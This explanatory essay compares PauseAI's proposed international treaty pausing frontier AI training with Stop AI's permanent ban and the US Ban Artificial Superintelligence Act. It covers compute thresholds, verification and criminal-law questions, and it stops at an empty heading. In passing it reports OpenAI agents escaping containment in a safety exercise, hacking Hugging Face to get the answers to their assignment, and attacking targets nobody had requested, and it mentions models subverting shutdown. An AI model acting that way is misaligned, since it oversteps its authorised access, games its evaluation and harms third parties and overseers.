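# PauseAI's treaty to pause frontier AI, compared with making superintelligence a crime

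## The two groups and the two kinds of ban

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want governments to halt development of the most powerful AI. They disagree about how long the halt should last and what protesters may do to bring it about. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. It asks for an international treaty and an agency to suspend the training of such systems until people know how to build them safely. Two activists who had left PauseAI founded Stop AI in 2024, and it wants a ban with no end date. A US bill from September 2026 would make superintelligence illegal under federal law.

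Both bans target AI systems at or beyond the level of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces a model from a large body of data, before anyone uses the model. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run uses 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can set a compute threshold in FLOP and license or forbid every run above it. A company can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

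Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Neither has an agreed test, and definitions of AGI vary widely, which is a bigger problem for prosecutors than for campaigners.

A treaty binds the states that join it. Each government then has to pass and enforce its own rules for the companies on its territory, and the other parties need a way to verify that it does. If a state cheats, the remedies are mostly political. A criminal prohibition binds people and companies directly, and anyone who commits the prohibited act within the country's jurisdiction can be prosecuted and punished. No foreign government has to agree first, so one country can pass such a law fairly quickly, but for the same reason the law doesn't stop laboratories elsewhere.

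How long a ban lasts doesn't depend on whether it is a treaty or a criminal law. A pause ends once a stated condition holds, such as proof of safety, whereas a permanent ban has no condition for lifting it. States could sign a permanent treaty, and a parliament could write a criminal law that lapses when a safety test succeeds. Both groups want national and international action, since PauseAI also wants national measures now and Stop AI also wants an international ban.

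### The 2023 letter

PauseAI took its name from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute called on all AI labs to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The institute suggested estimating a model's power from the amount of computation used to train it. It also wanted independent audits before training and a way to track large pools of computing hardware.

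The pause never happened. A year later, the institute observed that companies had put vast sums into training ever larger systems. Bill Gates had doubted that asking one group to pause would solve much, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects misaligned AI to cause human extinction, thought six months was far too short. He argued that making such systems safe might take decades, so the halt should be indefinite. PauseAI's position on duration is closer to Yudkowsky's than to the letter's, since its pause would last until a condition is met rather than for a fixed period.

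Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any great extent, he writes, and studying their risks felt like doing human psychology on bacteria. This objection is reasonable for laboratory research but much weaker for politics, because drafting a treaty and setting up inspections take years and do not require a capable model.

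### PauseAI and its namesakes

Meindertsma, who ran a software firm, had worried about AI since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It began as a chat server and a weekly call. PauseAI became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024, and in 2025 it advertised four paid posts, including leads for its British and French chapters. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then built up the French chapter, took over as leader in December 2025. Meindertsma now sits on the board.

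Several separate bodies share the name PauseAI. The international one, which members call PauseAI Global, coordinates a federation of more than fifteen national groups. Each chapter adopts the common charter, messages and code of conduct but decides most other things for itself. Global can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. PauseAI UK belongs to this federation. Its leader is Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025).

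PauseAI US is fully independent of the federation and collaborates with its chapters only informally, according to *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). The international body therefore has no authority over the group in the United States, the country that matters most to its treaty. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who used to work on wild animal welfare, founded and runs PauseAI US.

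They agree on the demand itself. PauseAI US also advocates an international treaty, though it expects most of the good effect to come from making milder safety measures politically possible. Fournes and his colleague Matilda da Rui take a similar view for the international body in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026). They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one emerged. They chose the pause because a movement needs one clear demand.

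That post, published in mid-2026, was an appeal for money on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the funding for AI safety. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Even so, the international body had only enough money to last until October. Fournes and da Rui estimated that it needed at least $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. With $3.5 million, it would also run paid campaigns. PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, or under $200,000 a year, so survival alone now required at least half as much again each year.

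The British chapter was worse off. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and Global could pay for it only until the end of June. The chapter's first appeal raised about £5,000, enough to run it for less than three weeks.

It is unclear whether the international body raised even the minimum it needed to survive by October. The wider funding shortage has continued. In late November, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and called for money to reach them within weeks. Vael Gates founded such a group and so is not neutral, but the British figures also suggest a shortage.

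Some donors hesitate because of how the groups are structured. One reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* thought the strategy was close to the best available but still had not donated, because companies in the US and China build frontier AI and PauseAI operates in neither country. Volunteers from Australia replied that smaller governments can press the two powers towards a deal. It is unclear how much influence would be lost along the way. Another commenter refused to fund either group because of what they saw as Elmore's vicious personal attacks on people in AI safety. They also faulted the international group for keeping the shared name and playing down the early links between the two. Other readers thought Elmore's bluntness did some good. The geographical objection seems more serious, since a donor who accepts it has a reason to fund the American group and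 not the federation.

### Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after both had been involved in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in protest. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI. Transformer reports that Stop AI has also continued to clash with the wider AI safety field. It has criticised Yudkowsky, even though he is about as alarmed by the danger as anyone, and one of its most prominent supporters is Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism.

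Neither founder belongs to the group now. Stop AI says it removed both in 2025. Kirchner disappeared that year after allegedly assaulting a fellow leader. As of April 2026, five people, including Valerie Sizemore, led the group jointly. The new leaders say they are deeply committed to nonviolence. The group still works mainly in San Francisco, outside AI companies' offices.

The table sets the two groups' demands side by side. Civil disobedience means openly and non-violently breaking a law to make a political demand.

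| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until developers can build the systems safely and under democratic control | Permanent |
| Scope | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | AGI and superintelligence |
| Who must act | Governments, by treaty, with national measures in the meantime | Governments, at home and through an international ban |
| Protest methods | Lawful and non-violent only | Non-violent, including civil disobedience |

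### Slower, but no pause

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of AI companies were also talking about slowing down. In September Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He calls this pacing and says it "does not mean halting model training".

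Amodei's attitude to a real pause seems to have hardened since. The September essay lists possible international agreements in order of difficulty, ending with a full pause. According to McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, Amodei supported a full pause but thought it unlikely. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

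The second essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

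Lifland and his colleagues want governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety work needs. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but they expect the work to take many years. That is longer than the American lead over China, so they think an international deal is necessary. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, is less patient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

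Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's September plan, so by the end of 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies had supported a slower pace, though none proposed stopping. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In a small step by the federal government, a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting in October, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also found that political funds favouring AI safety had become a major force before the midterm elections, while their best-known opponent, which had started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter. President Donald Trump, however, opposes robust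 regulation of AI.

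## How PauseAI's treaty would work

PauseAI publishes its proposal on a single web page and has revised it several times since 2024. Its central demand has stayed the same, but its plan for getting a treaty has changed.

### From a summit to a treaty

PauseAI (2024) expected the treaty to come out of a summit of national leaders, and wanted all 193 UN member states to sign it. The group had reason to favor summits, since its original goal was to persuade one government to host a summit on AI safety, and Britain announced one five weeks after PauseAI's first protest. The timing doesn't show that the protest had any influence. According to PauseAI, about a hundred people met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and all 28 countries present signed a declaration acknowledging the risks. The declaration was not binding.

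By February 2025 the summits had produced nothing binding, and PauseAI (2025) called for a new treaty process that would be fast, include both the United States and China, and give no single country a veto. That same month the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at the Paris summit, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*.

PauseAI's conditions are hard to meet together. A procedure can stop one state from blocking the text, but it can't make a state join. If the treaty is worthless without the United States and China, either country can in practice veto it by refusing to join.

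### The agency

The treaty would set up an international AI Safety Agency, which PauseAI (2026) models on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would approve training runs above a certain size and the release of finished models. Before a release, testers would try to provoke dangerous behaviour from the model (red-teaming). The agency would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

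These powers go well beyond the IAEA's. IAEA inspectors check what states declare, while national regulators license reactors. PauseAI's agency would do the licensing itself, so an American company would need an international body's permission to train a large model in Texas.

The April 2026 version adds a veto. A large enough coalition of signatory countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. PauseAI thinks a superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control. How often the veto would stop a deployment depends mostly on how many countries must agree to use it.

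### The 10^25 line

In October 2024 PauseAI asked for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A model counted as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The 2025 version applies to "the most powerful general AI systems". It keeps the parameter and FLOP thresholds but replaces the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, which is about what GPT-4 scored.

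A leading data-centre chip of 2023 performed roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, one chip would need 10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 790 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how long larger numbers of chips would take and how much power they would use if each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Power |
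|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 years | 1.4 kW |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 1.4 MW |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 14 MW |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 140 MW |

When PauseAI began, very few companies had trained a model above this threshold. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models, and the number is certainly higher now. The change of wording to "the most powerful" systems suggests a threshold that rises as models improve, but the numbers in the 2025 text still describe a model of GPT-4's size. If a treaty adopted those numbers today, companies could not train replacements for many of the models they already sell. The ban on training would not stop them from running the old ones. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause makes the same point about existing chatbots.

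PauseAI also suggests that the agency approve training runs for any model above a certain size, for example a billion parameters. This figure is far too low, because student projects would need the agency's approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which the chip above completes in three and a half days.

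The main threshold also weakens over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation that training needs. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^23, which 10,000 chips could finish in 26 hours. A company that stayed just under the threshold could then train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. For this reason, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for a procedure to lower the threshold over time. PauseAI's capability test also helps, since it applies to strong models regardless of how much computation they took. But a regulator has to apply the test before training, when the score can only be forecast.

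### Limits on algorithms and chips

PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million today. With costs falling threefold a year, the price would drop below $5,000 in a little over seven years, and no agency could then watch every run.

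PauseAI wants governments to consider limiting the publication of new training algorithms and of methods that get more out of existing models. In 2024 it compared this to how states suppress illegal pornography. By 2026 it cited biosecurity, where it thinks limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. It also suggests holding back progress in hardware, including lithography (the process that prints circuits onto chips), chip design and quantum computing.

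These are the most intrusive parts of the plan. A ban on large training runs affects fairly few companies, but limits on publication would reach every computer science department. The biosecurity comparison is also weak. Biologists can often recognise a paper that would help someone make a pathogen, but a method that halves the cost of training is ordinary good engineering, and nearly every AI company is looking for one.

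### Ending the pause

Developers could resume training the most powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety, and could build and deploy them only under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, may be unsolvable. If so, PauseAI would never allow the training, and its pause would be permanent, like the ban Stop AI wants.

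A guarantee is a very demanding standard. Aviation regulators certify only that accidents will be rare enough. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version specifies an acceptable level of risk, so the agency would have to choose one, and that choice would largely decide how long the pause lasted.

Some critics worry that if chips keep improving while training is paused, companies could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, an effect known as hardware overhang. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes pausing relevant chip improvements too. Others object that safety researchers need new models to study, and PauseAI says this is one reason to let the agency approve certain training runs.

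Another fear is that AI development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives most short-term progress and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace is probably right that work would eventually resume. It might resume slowly, but PauseAI would hardly consider that a drawback.

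### Precedents and acting alone

PauseAI argues largely from history that a treaty is possible. *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites the Montreal Protocol, which committed 197 countries to phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Emissions have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. The page also lists the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning. The declaration was not binding, but about 60 countries have since banned cloning at least in part, and there is no verified case of a cloned human.

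The ban on blinding lasers, which is not on that page, may be a closer precedent. According to Human Rights Watch, states adopted it in 1995, while the weapon was still in development. CNAS (2022), a Washington defence think tank, judges that the ban has worked remarkably well.

None of these is a very close match. Manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals, and armies could easily do without blinding lasers. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme. CNAS also reports the sceptics' argument that AI has countless civilian uses, unlike landmines or missiles. PauseAI replies that a pause would be easier in some ways, since it wouldn't take away any product people already use and few companies would lobby against it. The claim about lobbying looks much less plausible now, given the well-funded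 political opposition to AI safety in the 2026 midterms.

PauseAI says that the United States, or even California alone, should impose a pause now rather than wait for a treaty, because nearly all the leading companies are there. A government that regards uncontrollable AI as a danger would then have a national security reason to stop other countries from building it. PauseAI also suggests slowing companies down by banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable when people commit crimes with their systems. But it concedes that no country will hold back for long if its rivals don't.

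### A treaty without every country

Getting every country to sign looks unattainable, at least at the start, and other drafters don't ask for it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their plan, a group of states led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and limit dangerous research, while people would keep the AI applications they already have. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls many of its numerical thresholds best guesses.

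Denying chips is a plausible threat because few companies make them. As PauseAI points out, only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only TSMC in Taiwan can manufacture them. But China is developing its own supply, so the threat works much better if China is in the coalition.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews earlier proposals and cites PauseAI's, recommends a milder Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risks unacceptable, but the project would otherwise continue. PauseAI's treaty differs mainly in the burden of proof, because it would stop a project until someone showed that it was safe. According to the drafters' summary, *New AI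 safety treaty paper out*, the conditional treaty also needs both the United States and China.

All three plans depend on the United States and China. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, thinks enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for both at present. In its view, the United States has no incentive to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It thinks a crisis might change this.

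MIRI's *The Coalition* offers some encouragement with examples of former enemies becoming allies. Britain and France fought together against Russia 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars, and Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. But those allies were fighting a common enemy, and they didn't have to let each other's inspectors examine their most valuable technology.

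*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same website as the annotated draft, accepts military force as a last resort against a state that insists on building superintelligence despite a ban. PauseAI's 2024 and 2025 versions do not provide for military force. The omission makes the proposal easier to campaign for, but it leaves open what the agency would do if a government turned its inspectors away.

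A smaller coalition also has drawbacks. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a criticism of Amodei's approach, argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. This criticism applies less to a coalition that includes China. Starting with the two powers and adding other countries later seems the most realistic route, and PauseAI had moved some way towards it by 2025.

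### Detecting a secret training run

PauseAI lists several ways to detect violations. Inspectors would visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The agency would track chips and their locations, monitor energy use and financial flows, and reward whistleblowers. Some chips might report how they are being used.

A large, fast training run would be hard to hide from these checks. Ten thousand chips draw about as much power as ten thousand American homes. A cheater could use a thousand chips and a tenth of the power, but would have to keep the run secret for 290 days. If the agency had a 10% chance of discovering the project each month, the project would have a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of staying hidden for ten months. Verification can therefore deter cheaters without being perfect. However, more efficient algorithms would shorten the run, and PauseAI worries about methods that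 let people spread a run over many sites.

It is harder to tell what known chips are doing. Companies use the same hardware to train models and to run them for customers, so a busy data centre could be doing either. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors could learn much more from a company's code and weights, but China refuses that access. A technical solution would have to confirm how a data centre uses its chips without revealing the model.

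Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that, in August 2026, a small group of engineers was still developing the technology to verify a slowdown. A treaty signed now would probably have to rely at first on chip registers, power records and site visits. These should detect a secret data centre as large as today's largest, but would be much less reliable for detecting small training runs or forbidden work inside a licensed facility.

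### Pausing first

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over whether anyone should stop before the others do. Scott Alexander had attacked a position he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that its supporters believe AI companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do, and that employees should quit. By his account, they also believe that a country with the same worries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China keeps racing.

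Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, as he repeated in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). But he thinks it will probably fail, and he wants to protect a fallback called Plan C. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the more careful companies widen their lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the time their lead gives them to work on safety. They release their system just before less careful rivals catch up. If the careful companies have already stopped, they won't have a lead to use this way.

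Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Plan C is effectively the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since both tell people who believe they are the good guys to go faster. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. He expects that reasonable forms of stopping first would help even Plan C, though he is unsure.

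Irving (2026) gives the most practical answer in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, where he says Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped work on capabilities, defines the pause in its own terms and moves staff to alignment and products. If nobody follows, it resumes training. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others pause too, because each company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

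How much harm a failed attempt would do depends on the size of the lead. In the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), one participant noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, a score an American model had first passed six months earlier. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead, which seems right if the index is a fair guide. That reasoning would not extend to a pause of several years. Lifland and his colleagues, who want to pause before negotiating with China, would have development resume if the talks failed and China was set on racing, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

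PauseAI's call for national action now comes close to what Alexander criticises, because the 2024 and 2025 versions don't say what a country should do if no other country follows. PauseAI could answer him by adopting Irving's condition, but it would then have to accept that training might resume before anyone knew how to make it safe, which *Mitigating pause failures* rules out.

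## A permanent ban and a criminal offence

Stop AI asks for more than PauseAI does and gives less detail about how to carry it out. Its 2025 proposal calls on governments to end all work on general-purpose AI, destroy existing general-purpose models and ban new ones. It counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose. Governments would disband companies that only build such models and make larger companies close the divisions responsible. They would also track computer hardware the way they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and refuse it to companies that kept trying to build these models.

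The ban would cover almost every chatbot now on sale. Destroying the models would be harder than banning them. A government can order OpenAI to delete its models, but anyone can download the weights of many comparable ones, and nobody knows how many copies people have kept.

Some of Stop AI's demands have little to do with superintelligence. The group would outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. These ideas may appeal to artists and trade unions, but they would probably make the law much harder to pass. Stop AI still wants a permanent ban, but it is unclear how many of the details its present leaders would defend, since the text dates from the year the group removed both its founders.

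Stop AI wants to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there. It cites a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limiting how powerful models can become, even at the risk of falling behind China. It would then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their governments if those governments kept developing AI. Its plan for China is weak, because it relies on the group's "faith" that people in both countries will want the same thing.

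### The 10^12 cap

As a first step, Stop AI wants governments to immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that PauseAI uses. Because better algorithms will make that limit obsolete, Stop AI also wants a cap of 10^12 FLOP, which is ten trillion times lower. A data-centre chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second would reach that cap in 2.5 milliseconds, and an ordinary laptop would reach it in about a second.

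This cap would ban almost every useful neural network. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, half a million times the cap. The cap would also ban programs that read medical scans or transcribe speech, whereas PauseAI explicitly leaves narrow systems alone and gives image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example. Stop AI knows that its cap would be disruptive and suggests phasing out the affected systems gradually, but then says it would prefer to do it fast because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

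Stop AI may have confused a speed with a total when it set its cap. It compares the cap to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPS, or 80 trillion operations per second. The cap limits the total number of operations, and Watson would have reached it in about 12 milliseconds.

A very low cap would take longer for better algorithms to make ineffective. If they cut the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, it would take about 27 years for 10^12 FLOP to achieve what 10^25 does now, since 3^27 is roughly 7.6 × 10^12. But inspectors couldn't enforce that cap, because every laptop can exceed it in a second. A cap of 10^21 would last about eight years at the same rate of progress, and one data-centre chip would need a month to reach it.

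### Proof of safety

Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent because it thinks no experiment could prove that an AGI will never develop a goal that leads to human extinction. It concludes that people should never build one, even to cure cancer or fix the climate. PauseAI's pause, by contrast, could end if safety were guaranteed.

Stop AI is right about the limits of testing. Suppose a system passes every one of a million independent tests. A statistician could then be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in a million. If it then performed a billion tasks a day, it could still fail about 3,000 of them. This estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

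However, no number of tests can show that a bridge will stand forever either. People build bridges anyway, because a collapse kills a limited number of people and engineers learn from it. Stop AI's conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that humanity might not recover from the first serious failure of an AGI. Someone who doubts this can accept Stop AI's whole argument about experiments and still reject the ban.

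The argument also covers only experimental evidence. Researchers might instead understand a model well enough to predict its behaviour, or prove mathematically that it cannot do certain things. But a proof would still rest on assumptions about the world where the system operates, so PauseAI's guarantee, taken literally, is nearly as hard to meet as Stop AI believes.

In practice the two groups differ more over who decides. PauseAI's agency could find that developers had met the condition. Stop AI wants a US agency whose members must already believe that controlling an AGI is impossible. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would lobby any regulator able to approve development, and this requirement would protect the ban from that pressure. But if someone did solve the problem, the solution would be judged by officials chosen because they believed it was impossible.

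### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Stop AI's proposal specifies no offence and no prison term. A criminal law needs both, and it usually must also define the state of mind that makes a person guilty. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an attempt at such a law. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

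Sanders and Casar were reacting partly to an incident that became public in July. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The release presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the promise each had made to stop or pause if its systems became too capable for its safeguards.

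The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, had used a broader definition that would have included AGI, because it covered systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

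Even the narrower wording doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a model might beat the average person at 700 but the best specialist at only 200, which would make it illegal by the first standard but legal by the second. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so defence lawyers would probably raise this ambiguity first.

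The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The condition for ending the pause is much easier to meet than PauseAI's, since a government can hire officials and write rules before anyone has learned to make AI safe. But a president who disliked the department could also prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

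Anyone who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies that broke the new law would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a term that normally means forced dissolution. Unlike the bill, Stop AI would disband companies for the work they already do.

Sanders and Casar liken the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker on intent, because a laboratory could train a model that turned out far more capable than planned, while nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident. Their proposed penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they knowingly take a substantial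 and unjustifiable risk.

If prosecutors had to prove intent, such a laboratory would nearly always escape conviction. To prove recklessness, they would need to show that its staff had foreseen the danger, and the company's own forecasts and safety tests would be the obvious evidence. To avoid creating such evidence, some companies might choose not to run those tests.

The new department would enforce the ban with advice from a board of experts. It would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The Justice Department would presumably still bring the criminal cases.

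Some people whom the bill could send to prison support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who both back a ban. But the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass by early January 2027, when the current term ends, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

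### Models already in use

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and a company's internal use would count as deployment.

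Reason objects that this would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models can hack computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but a model that automates research would be illegal either way.

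The objection looks correct as a reading of the text, but Sanders and Casar may not regard this as a mistake, since they cite the same abilities as reasons for the ban. Their earlier summary also suggests a milder way to treat existing models, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. That might work for some of the traits, but the ability to speed up AI research is mostly ordinary skill in programming and mathematics, which a company could hardly remove without ruining the model for other work.

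Once the department was running, it could grant charters for models above 10^25 operations, but any good programming model would probably still have a forbidden trait, so the temporary pause would become permanent for those models. The words "possess" and "fund" might also apply to a business that had downloaded an open model, or a pension fund that had bought new shares in an AI company.

An offence defined by the amount of computation used in training would be easier to prosecute, because a company could not plausibly claim that it did not know how large its own training run was. But it would miss dangerous models trained with less computation, which is presumably why the sponsors added a test of capabilities.

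### Temporary or permanent

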